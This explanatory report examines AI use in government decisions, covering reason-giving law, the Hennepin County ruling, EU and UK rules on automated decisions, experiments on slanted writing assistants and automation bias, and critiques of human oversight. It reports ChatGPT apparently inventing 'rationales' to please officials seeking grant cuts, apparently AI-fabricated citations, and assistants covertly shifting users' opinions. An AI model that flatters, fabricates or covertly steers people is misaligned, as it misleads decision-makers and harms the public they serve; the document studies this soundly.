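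McMahon also examined ChatGPT's explanations for its labels. According to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, she suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied "rationales" to satisfy them. She noted an "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of these rationales. An agency that adopted such explanations as its own would have had them on file, but might still have failed to meet the separate legal requirement to give reasons.

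### The duty to give reasons

Reasons let the affected person judge whether a decision is worth challenging, and a court or ombudsman can then test those reasons. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do, and courts often require them for fairness. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, regard detailed reasons as central to whether automated decisions comply with EU legal principles. They add that public bodies must adapt the programming of their software to the principles of good administration, whether they wrote the software or bought it.

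In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency can fail this test by ignoring an important part of the problem, giving an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or giving no explanation at all.

The US Supreme Court held in *SEC v Chenery* (1943) that an agency must defend its action on the grounds it gave when it acted. English courts are a little more flexible and may let a body clarify its reasons later, but they are wary of new ones. If lawyers could supply fresh reasons at the hearing, the court would be judging a decision that nobody had made, and agencies would have less incentive to think before they act. The rule is more important now that a chatbot can take seconds to write a plausible justification for almost any decision, even one made months ago.

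Officials can still sign reasons they have never considered. Suppose the agriculture minister adopts an AI-drafted policy with four pages of justification and reads only the title. The reasons are on record at the right time, and American courts would probably judge them on their merits, because they are usually reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking. The approach in *Pintarich* was almost the opposite. The difference could matter in practice because the US Transportation Department plans to use AI to draft regulations.

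Courts make an exception for false reasons. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. A challenger could argue that reasons a minister signed without reading were not the minister's own, even though the minister had not invented a pretext.

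### The Hennepin County ruling

In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (August 2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia examined official reasons that appeared to rest partly on studies that do not exist. Since 2010 Congress has paid for local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money is for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the rest is for testing new ones.

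In June 2026 the health department published two notices inviting applications for the next grants. They required programmes to promote abstinence and "body literacy", the department's term for knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later the department ended nearly all the existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued.

Judge Christopher Cooper found that the notices cited public health studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He then quoted a declaration, filed by the plaintiffs, in which Kate Talmor said that five of the seven cited articles "could not be found as cited". Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

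News reports made the finding sound firmer than it was. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) attributes the breakdown of the citations to Cooper, although he was quoting Talmor. Cooper said that the citations looked like AI's work, but he did not find that the department had used AI, and nobody from the department had explained where they came from. Whether a chatbot or an employee invented a study made little difference to the legal result, because a study that does not exist cannot support anything.

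The citations were also only a small part of the case. The department had acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, and the evidence before the court suggested that no existing programme met the new requirements, so no programme that met them could have been evaluated and shown to work. This requirement would probably have been hard to defend even if all seven citations had been correct.

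Cooper found several other likely defects. The department had told applicants not to "normalize" teenage sexual activity but had not defined the term, which left them unsure what they could teach. It had not addressed evidence that abstinence-only teaching is ineffective, or Congress's decision to provide a separate $35 million for such teaching. It had suggested that contraception might cause later infertility, despite extensive evidence to the contrary. It had also cut grants from five years to two without addressing its earlier view that shorter grants gave programmes too little time.

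At the hearing, the government's lawyer told Cooper that not every programme had to address abstinence or body literacy, and that teachers could discuss sex if the discussion suited the pupils' ages. Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, but they came from "counsel, not the agency", and the notices made both subjects compulsory. Accepting the qualifications would have meant judging a milder policy than the one the department had published, and would have been unfair to organisations that had read the notices and decided not to apply. Congress had given the department the power to set grant conditions, and the government's lawyer could not use that power by explaining the conditions differently in court.

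Cooper's ruling was preliminary: he had an incomplete record and warned that his conclusions might change. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops the department from implementing the new policy until a final ruling. Cooper declined to restore the cancelled grants because it was uncertain whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had jurisdiction over them. Georgetown Law lists filings from mid-September in which the two sides were still arguing over a motion to hold the funds.

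Even a final defeat would not necessarily end the policy. An agency that loses for lack of good reasons can usually decide again, so the health department could look for real studies and explain its choices properly. But however good its new reasons were, it would still be bound by the limits Congress had set on the money.

### European rules on automated decisions

The rules on authority and reasons apply to general policies as well as to decisions about one person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a rule only for decisions about individuals. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them with suitable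 safeguards.

If the agriculture ministry were in an EU country, refusing a farmer's claim would almost certainly have a legal effect. The ministry would therefore need either legislation that allowed automated refusals or officials who took a real part in each one. Under regulators' guidance, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and a token gesture is not enough.

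A case can fall under Article 22 even when a human makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice showed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the data and the calculation. SCHUFA explained its methods in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only prepared scores while its customers made the decisions.

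The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. If the score counted only as preparation, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank would not have the information to give one, a gap the ruling was meant to close.

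Unlike the Australian majority in *Pintarich*, which found no decision because an official had not thought about the interest, the Court of Justice found a decision before anybody at the bank had acted. If the agriculture ministry's officials approve 98% of the AI's recommendations, a farmer could argue that each recommendation was the real decision. A court might distinguish a ministry's internal system because SCHUFA was a separate company, but the concern that a human formality could defeat a person's rights is the same. The Court of Justice did not say how often a human must disagree with a score for it to stop counting as a decision. A high rate of agreement may just mean that the system is accurate, so courts would probably need to look at what the officials did with each claim.

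In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This change would matter more to banks than to a ministry deciding claims under a statute.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging people's eligibility for essential public benefits, which might cover some flood compensation. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight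 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits.

The Act's high-risk list does not include writing the criteria for flood compensation, although those criteria would affect all 3,000 farmers. A ministry could therefore use AI to draft the criteria without any duty of oversight under Article 14, but could face that duty when it used AI to apply them to one farmer. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people. For the criteria themselves, the older rules on authority and reasons give farmers more protection than the Act does.

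### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that came into force in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in most circumstances if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

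Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not specify how long a person must spend on a case or how much of the file they must read, but ministers can make regulations that describe what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

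If a British official approved two hundred AI-drafted refusals an hour, the ministry would struggle to show that the official was meaningfully involved. Data protection law would still allow the refusals if the ministry offered farmers the required safeguards, but that law does not give the ministry a power to decide by computer. The ministry would still have to show that the refusals were the minister's decisions, either under Carltona or under a statute that let a computer make them.

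## How an AI draft shapes a decision before anyone approves it

The rules on authority and reasons apply mainly when somebody adopts a text. By then, whoever or whatever wrote it may already have shaped much of the decision. Suppose a town council has to cut £400,000 from its library budget. An officer asks a chatbot for an options paper, edits the result and sends it to the councillors, who debate it and vote. The decision is legally theirs, but they probably chose from the paper's options and relied on its facts.

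### Experiments on writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on whether a writing assistant can change what people write and think. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest, split into two groups, had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers did not tell participants that they had set the assistant to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

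Independent judges then rated each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, each assistant moved the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation. Convenience explains some of this shift, because the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But even those who spent four to six minutes on the post shifted by about a third of a standard deviation.

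The assistants had a smaller effect on what people believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

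Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers published two follow-up experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured testing, some first read a list of the AI's arguments, and some had no help. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those without help. This was true even of the 30% or so who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

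In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted AI assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

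These experiments were randomised, so they are good evidence that the assistants caused the shifts. They measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. That seems sensible, though people's opinions shifted in the second experiment even though they had recorded them on a scale weeks earlier. Writing out one's reasons just before seeing a draft might work better.

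### Options, framing and starting points

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers began by searching their memories for something to say, but once suggestions appeared, they mostly considered whether they agreed with them. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." The topic was again social media and the assistant was again slanted, so the study is better evidence of how the influence works than of how widely it occurs.

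An AI draft can therefore influence which options people consider. In the logs, the odds that an essay mentioned a topic were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested that topic. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued what people had already written and so sometimes repeated their topics. But people assigned to the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and that difference is harder to explain by the assistant repeating their topics.

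The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. The councillors are in the same position if the chatbot lists closing two branches, shortening hours everywhere or using volunteers. They can vote for any of these. A councillor could also propose moving a branch into the health centre, but would have no costings for it, while the listed options would each have a page of figures.

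A draft also frames the problem. If the officer asks a chatbot how to make the library service "financially sustainable", the draft will probably compare branches by cost per visit. If the officer asks who would lose access to a library, the draft could use the same figures and make a different branch look expendable. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) warns that language models tend to reinforce the premises of a prompt. The chatbot may therefore be returning the officer's own framing in more authoritative prose.

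People who edit an AI's suggestion often keep its framing. One participant interviewed by Bhat and colleagues deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they doubted that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit made the claim more cautious, but the sentence still addressed whether social media is good or bad. Another participant disliked the assistant's suggestions and argued against them, and so still wrote about the same points.

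The draft's proposals also become a starting point for bargaining, which psychologists call an anchor. If the paper recommends closing three branches, the councillors may close two and feel they have won a concession, even though two closures would have looked drastic if it had recommended none. The interviews offer some support for this, since people kept the substance of suggestions they reworded. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one said. But nobody in the study was negotiating over a number, and 19 interviews cannot show how strong the effect is.

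### Omissions and borrowed reasons

Omissions are harder to notice than a bad option or a slanted framing. Suppose the bus that connects one neighbourhood to the central library stopped running last month. The officer did not ask the chatbot about buses, and the chatbot had no information about the change, so the paper does not mention it. A councillor can check the cost of each branch because the figure is in the paper, but will think of the bus only if they already know about it.

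In the logs, people writing with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than unaided writers did. This is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers had made the assistants one-sided. The assistant also gave some people ideas, and one participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without it. AI could easily broaden what each writer considers while leading all of them to consider the same things.

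An AI draft can also supply reasons that the decision-makers did not have. The councillors want to save money, but the chatbot adds that residents increasingly read online and that larger libraries offer a better service, and the councillors repeat this to angry residents. Decision-makers can legitimately learn good reasons from an adviser, but reasons that played no part in the decision are a problem when they hide the one that did. Residents will then argue about reading habits instead of the budget.

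People may also come to believe the reasons. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan several possible explanations for the shifts in opinion. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. The first two explanations apply more to the officer than to the councillors, who only read the paper, but the third could apply to both.

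### Summaries of papers and consultations

A councillor who reads an AI's one-page summary of a sixty-page report votes based on the facts the AI chose to include. The councillor can still open the full report, but the summary was meant to save them from reading it.

AI summaries of public consultations can leave out the conditions people attach to their support. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Such a system could count a resident who accepts a library closure "as long as the bus keeps running" simply as a supporter. A careful summary would include the condition, but the officer has to know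 to ask for it.

The research by Bhat and colleagues incidentally shows how categories can hide meaningful points. They used language models to sort the text of the essays into 20 topics and discarded whatever did not fit. After manually checking part of the discarded text, they estimated that meaningful points outside the 20 topics made up 4.7% of the data. This omission hardly matters when researchers want to know what most people wrote about. But consultations are partly meant to find the one reply in 1,200 from somebody who has noticed a fault in the plan, and that reply is among the least likely to fit a common category.

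### From individuals to committees

The experiments tested people who wrote short texts alone, online and for a small payment. An officer who drafts a paper with a chatbot is in a fairly similar position, though with more expertise and more at stake. The councillors are more like the people who read the list of arguments, and reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant. Most commercial chatbots are presumably less one-sided about libraries than the assistants in the experiments were about social media. But they can write the entire paper, whereas those assistants suggested at most a sentence or two at a time.

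Debate should reduce the influence further. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant were three times as likely to notice its slant, and a council usually includes someone who disagrees. But more than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. Debate also helps less when the draft leaves something out, since councillors of every party may not have thought of the bus.

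A group vote can also magnify a small effect. Suppose seven councillors vote independently and each is equally likely to vote for or against closing the branches. The chance of a majority for closure is 50%. If the paper raises each councillor's chance of voting for closure to 60%, the chance of a majority rises to 71%. The increase of ten percentage points for each councillor matches what Jakesch and colleagues found in their survey for the favourable assistant. Real councillors follow their parties and persuade each other, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it is a reason to care about a slight slant in a paper the whole council reads.

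### The US Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department regulates areas including aircraft safety and gas pipelines. At a demonstration in December, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, one of them recalled. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for the White House's regulatory review office in 30 days, a process that can otherwise take months or years for complex rules.

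Staff would do the rest and catch mistakes. One employee thought they would only "proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. That comparison probably underrates current models, but the concern about who makes the choices in a draft would remain even with a better model.

The main reason for the plan was speed. The presenter reportedly said that most of the explanatory text in the department's rules was "word salad" that Gemini could produce. Zerzan said that the rules needed only to be "good enough" and spoke of "flooding the zone". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Strategy* gives a more sober reason for adopting AI in general, that the transport network now involves too much data and moves too fast for traditional management. The department had also lost nearly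 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, on net, since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. This may make automated drafting more attractive, but it leaves fewer people who can tell what is missing from a draft.

Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and still make few of the decisions, if staff first settle what a rule should require and Gemini then writes two hundred pages of explanation. The demonstration suggested the opposite order. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would mean that Gemini had written the justification before anyone had devised the rule.

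Ascher concludes that the department is set to let language models make decisions. This goes further than the evidence, which comes from a demonstration and notes of a meeting. He also cites a prediction that humans will end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", but the official who made it was speaking at a conference about the department's adoption of AI in general. Ascher makes a stronger case that proofreading may not satisfy an agency's duty to consider the relevant factors and explain its choice, although he acknowledges that no court has tested this argument.

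Public comments on a proposed rule might correct a poor draft. But American courts generally require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that wants to change its first draft substantially may have to start again. This makes a first draft harder for an agency to abandon than for a town council. If the department also uses AI to sort the comments, AI will influence both the proposal and what officials learn about the objections to it.

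The plan was under way by January, when a staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Other agencies have similar tools. The Treasury has reported one that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen said the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all (Skerry, 2026). By July, Newhouse (2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

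The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) now has an AI policy dated 26 August, although its effective date still reads "JULY XX". When staff use AI for a "final DOT action document", a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results, which is more than proofreading. But a proposed rule is arguably not a final action, and a draft has the most influence at the proposal stage. The policy also calls for human oversight at every phase of an AI system's life, without explaining what that involves for someone drafting a proposal. It does not mention the 30-day target or the share of the work that Gemini should do.

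### What human drafters already do

Human drafters steer decisions too. An officer who wants to close two branches can list that option between closing none and closing five to make it look moderate. Managers sometimes hire consultants to recommend what the managers already want. In many American courts, law clerks write first drafts of opinions, and a judge who edits one starts from the clerk's reasoning. Few people would say that the clerk decided the case. An AI draft's influence is therefore not enough to show that the councillors did not decide, unless the same is true of most institutional decisions.

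One difference is speed. An officer who spends three weeks on a paper will probably talk to the branch managers, and one of them may mention the bus. If AI produces the draft in five minutes, the officer can still call them but no longer needs to in order to complete the paper. Speed could also weaken the influence of any single draft, because the councillors could ask for a full case for each of six options, or for the best argument against the officer's recommendation. No officer would have had time to write these before. The Transportation Department's leaders seem to want the speed so they can produce more rules, rather than compare more versions of each one.

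Another difference is that many institutions may use the same model. Jakesch and colleagues note that a model can favour an opinion by accident, without its developers knowing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites growing evidence that models favour particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. If two hundred councils ask the same model how to save money on libraries, many of them may overlook the health centre. A councillor who looks for other ideas in neighbouring councils might then find the same three options. This would not be entirely new, since large consultancies have long sold similar advice to many clients. The councils' prompts and local documents would also differ, which could make the drafts less alike. A fault in one model is also easier to correct, once somebody finds it, than the separate habits of two hundred officers.

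The most important difference between an AI draft and an officer's is probably that nobody can question the author of the AI draft. If a councillor asks why the paper leaves out the health centre, an officer who wrote it can reply that the rent was too high, or admit to having forgotten it. A chatbot would answer too, but less reliably. Councillors also get to know their officers and can allow for a finance director who always prefers closures, but they know much less about a model's leanings. A post on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment argues that agencies and courts need information about how a model was trained to assess whether improper factors influenced a rule, but that federal purchasing rules are badly suited to obtaining it.

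Gualdi and Cordella (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making*, describe a similar mixture of human and machine contributions as "entangled accountability", in which the two share responsibility. Both do influence the decision, but responsibility stays with the human. The councillors can still question the officer who used the chatbot, and the officer should be able to explain what they asked the chatbot for, what they changed and which facts they checked.

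Those questions are easier to answer if the officer has kept the prompts. The Transportation Department's policy is to delete AI prompts and outputs automatically after seven days, although staff must first move any official records to a proper filing system. If a rule takes the planned 30 days to reach the White House's reviewers, any unsaved prompts from the first three weeks will be gone before the reviewers see the draft.

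## Why human review misses errors, and what makes it work

The council's head of libraries has to sign off the library paper before it reaches the councillors. Sign-off is the formal approval of a text, whether or not the approver has examined it. She can stop the paper, but she controls what the councillors read only if she would stop a bad draft. If she would approve the paper as readily with the wrong rent as with the right one, her approval makes no difference to the figures.

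A high approval rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the drafts are good. In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, and officials do not see this figure when they use the system. The officials seem to be deferring to it, although a system meant to err on the side of caution will raise many false alarms. Agreeing is also easier, because an official who changes a rating needs a second person to validate the change.

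### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that reviewers make when they trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). The head of libraries would make an error of commission by approving the wrong rent, and an error of omission by failing to notice that the paper under review ignores the discontinued bus.

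Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was a simulation with a high error rate, so the results do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in hospitals, but they do show that even experts can make errors in their own field when a machine first gives them a wrong answer.

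Experiments with chatbots have had similar results. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. A reviewer's feeling of having understood a draft is therefore poor evidence that the draft is sound.

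In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, the share who answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. In a third experiment, some participants received a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed good advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

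That is encouraging, but even with the bonus and feedback, people accepted most of the faulty advice. The feedback would also be hard to reproduce in a council, where the head of libraries might find out in a year that the paper was wrong about the rent, and may never learn what it left out.

Training does not seem to be enough to make reviewers catch AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose advice had none. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even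 when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. This matters for review because "I don't know" is often the right response to a claim whose source a reviewer cannot find.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker effects or none. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests the physicians were not copying the chatbot, but it does not show that they would have caught its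 mistakes.

Effort probably explains part of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. An officer who can approve a paper with one click, but must write a memo to reject it, has a similar reason to approve it.

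### Judging before or after seeing the answer

Having people judge a case before they see a machine's answer might keep that answer from distorting their judgement. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment of the last one contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and half saw it afterwards.

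In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. Those who judged first then saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or modify it, and only 43.2% of them were right at that step. The other group scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Few people in either group accepted the AI's mistake. Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted it, 58 gave the right answer, and 67 chose "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. A reviewer may likewise resist a bad recommendation but still settle on a compromise that the evidence does not support.

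A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong answers were more accurate at first, but lost this advantage once they saw them. Afterwards, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. The participants were members of the public, not officials, though the cases were deliberately easy.

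People therefore judge better when they judge first, but they then abandon that judgement. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party, such as an auditor or a committee, settle any disagreement. This works only if somebody keeps the first judgement. If the head of libraries wrote, before reading the draft, that closing the Eastgate branch would cut off people without cars, the councillors could ask why that point is missing from the paper she approved.

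### The arithmetic of review

Even a careful reviewer is likely to miss something in a draft with several errors. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance of catching all *k* errors is *d*ᵏ, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − *d*ᵏ. For a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the chance of missing at least one in a draft with five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

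| Chance of catching each error | One error | Five errors | Twenty errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The last three columns show the chance that the reviewer misses at least one error. In practice, whether a reviewer catches one error is not independent of whether they catch the others. A tired reviewer may miss several and a fresh one may catch them all, so a completely clean result is somewhat more likely than the formula implies. But the average share of errors missed stays the same, at one in five for the reviewer who catches 80%.

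A second reviewer who is equally good and works separately would miss a fifth of what the first missed. Together they would catch 96% of errors, and the chance that at least one of the five survives would fall to about 18%. The improvement depends on the two reviewers missing different errors. If the second reviewer skims because the first has already signed, the chance stays close to 67%.

Some checks take little effort, however. The notices in the Hennepin County case cited seven articles, five of which reportedly could not be found as cited. A reviewer who looked up one at random would have had a 5/7, or 71%, chance of finding the problem. Looking up two would have exposed it about 95% of the time, since the chance of picking both good references is 2/7 × 1/6, or about 5%. Looking up three would have been certain to expose it, because only two references were good.

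Spot checks are less useful when errors are rare. If only one of the seven references is bad, checking two at random finds it 29% of the time. If one of forty is bad, the chance falls to 5%. Spot checks mostly identify drafts that are bad throughout, so a reviewer who finds a fabricated citation should return the draft or check every reference. Deleting only that citation would leave any others in place.

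Spot checks also cannot find an omission, such as the discontinued bus, or a slanted framing, since every figure on the page may be correct. Suppose a draft has four factual errors, each of which the head of libraries would catch 99% of the time, and one omission that she would catch 20% of the time. The chance that she misses at least one factual error is about 4%, but the chance that she misses at least one of the five problems is 81%. More fact-checking would barely lower that figure, but writing a list of questions before reading the draft might, because she could then compare the draft with the list.

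### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green thinks this weakness undermines many policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions without any human involvement, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee the algorithms, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot.

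His second objection follows from the first. An agency that buys a doubtful system can defend it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If that official cannot detect the system's mistakes, the oversight rule gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor blame front-line staff for its failures. On this view, a bad oversight rule can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the system on its merits.

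One objection is that Green is too pessimistic about people. Studies of experts doing realistic work partly support this, but the radiologists were experts too. A stronger objection is that review can improve. Shaw and Nave's bonus and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected bad advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that warnings can reduce how much non-experts absorb an AI's bias in a simulated medical task, although warnings did not help people writing with a slanted assistant. Green expected such objections and doubted that the improvements would be large enough. Later results are compatible with his view, because people caught more errors but still missed many.

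Another argument for human sign-off is that it ensures a person answers for the decision, however many errors that person catches. This is a good reason to have a named decision-maker, but it does not justify telling the public that this person will catch the machine's mistakes.

Green would limit what agencies automate. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that people can actually oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it. This seems right for a system that scores thousands of benefit claims. It would be excessive for every paper an officer drafts with a chatbot, but a council could still apply the central idea by testing its review process once before relying on it.

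His argument is also somewhat weaker for drafts than for scores. An official who sees only that a prisoner is "high risk" has little to examine, whereas a library paper contains claims and reasons that a reader can check. But events eventually show whether a score was right, while nobody may ever know whether closing a different branch would have been better.

### The moral crumple zone

Green's worry about front-line staff is what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, at the expense of a nearby person who had little control over it.

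One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. They couldn't read the reactor's water level directly and had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Yet the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error", meaning error by the operators rather than the designers or managers.

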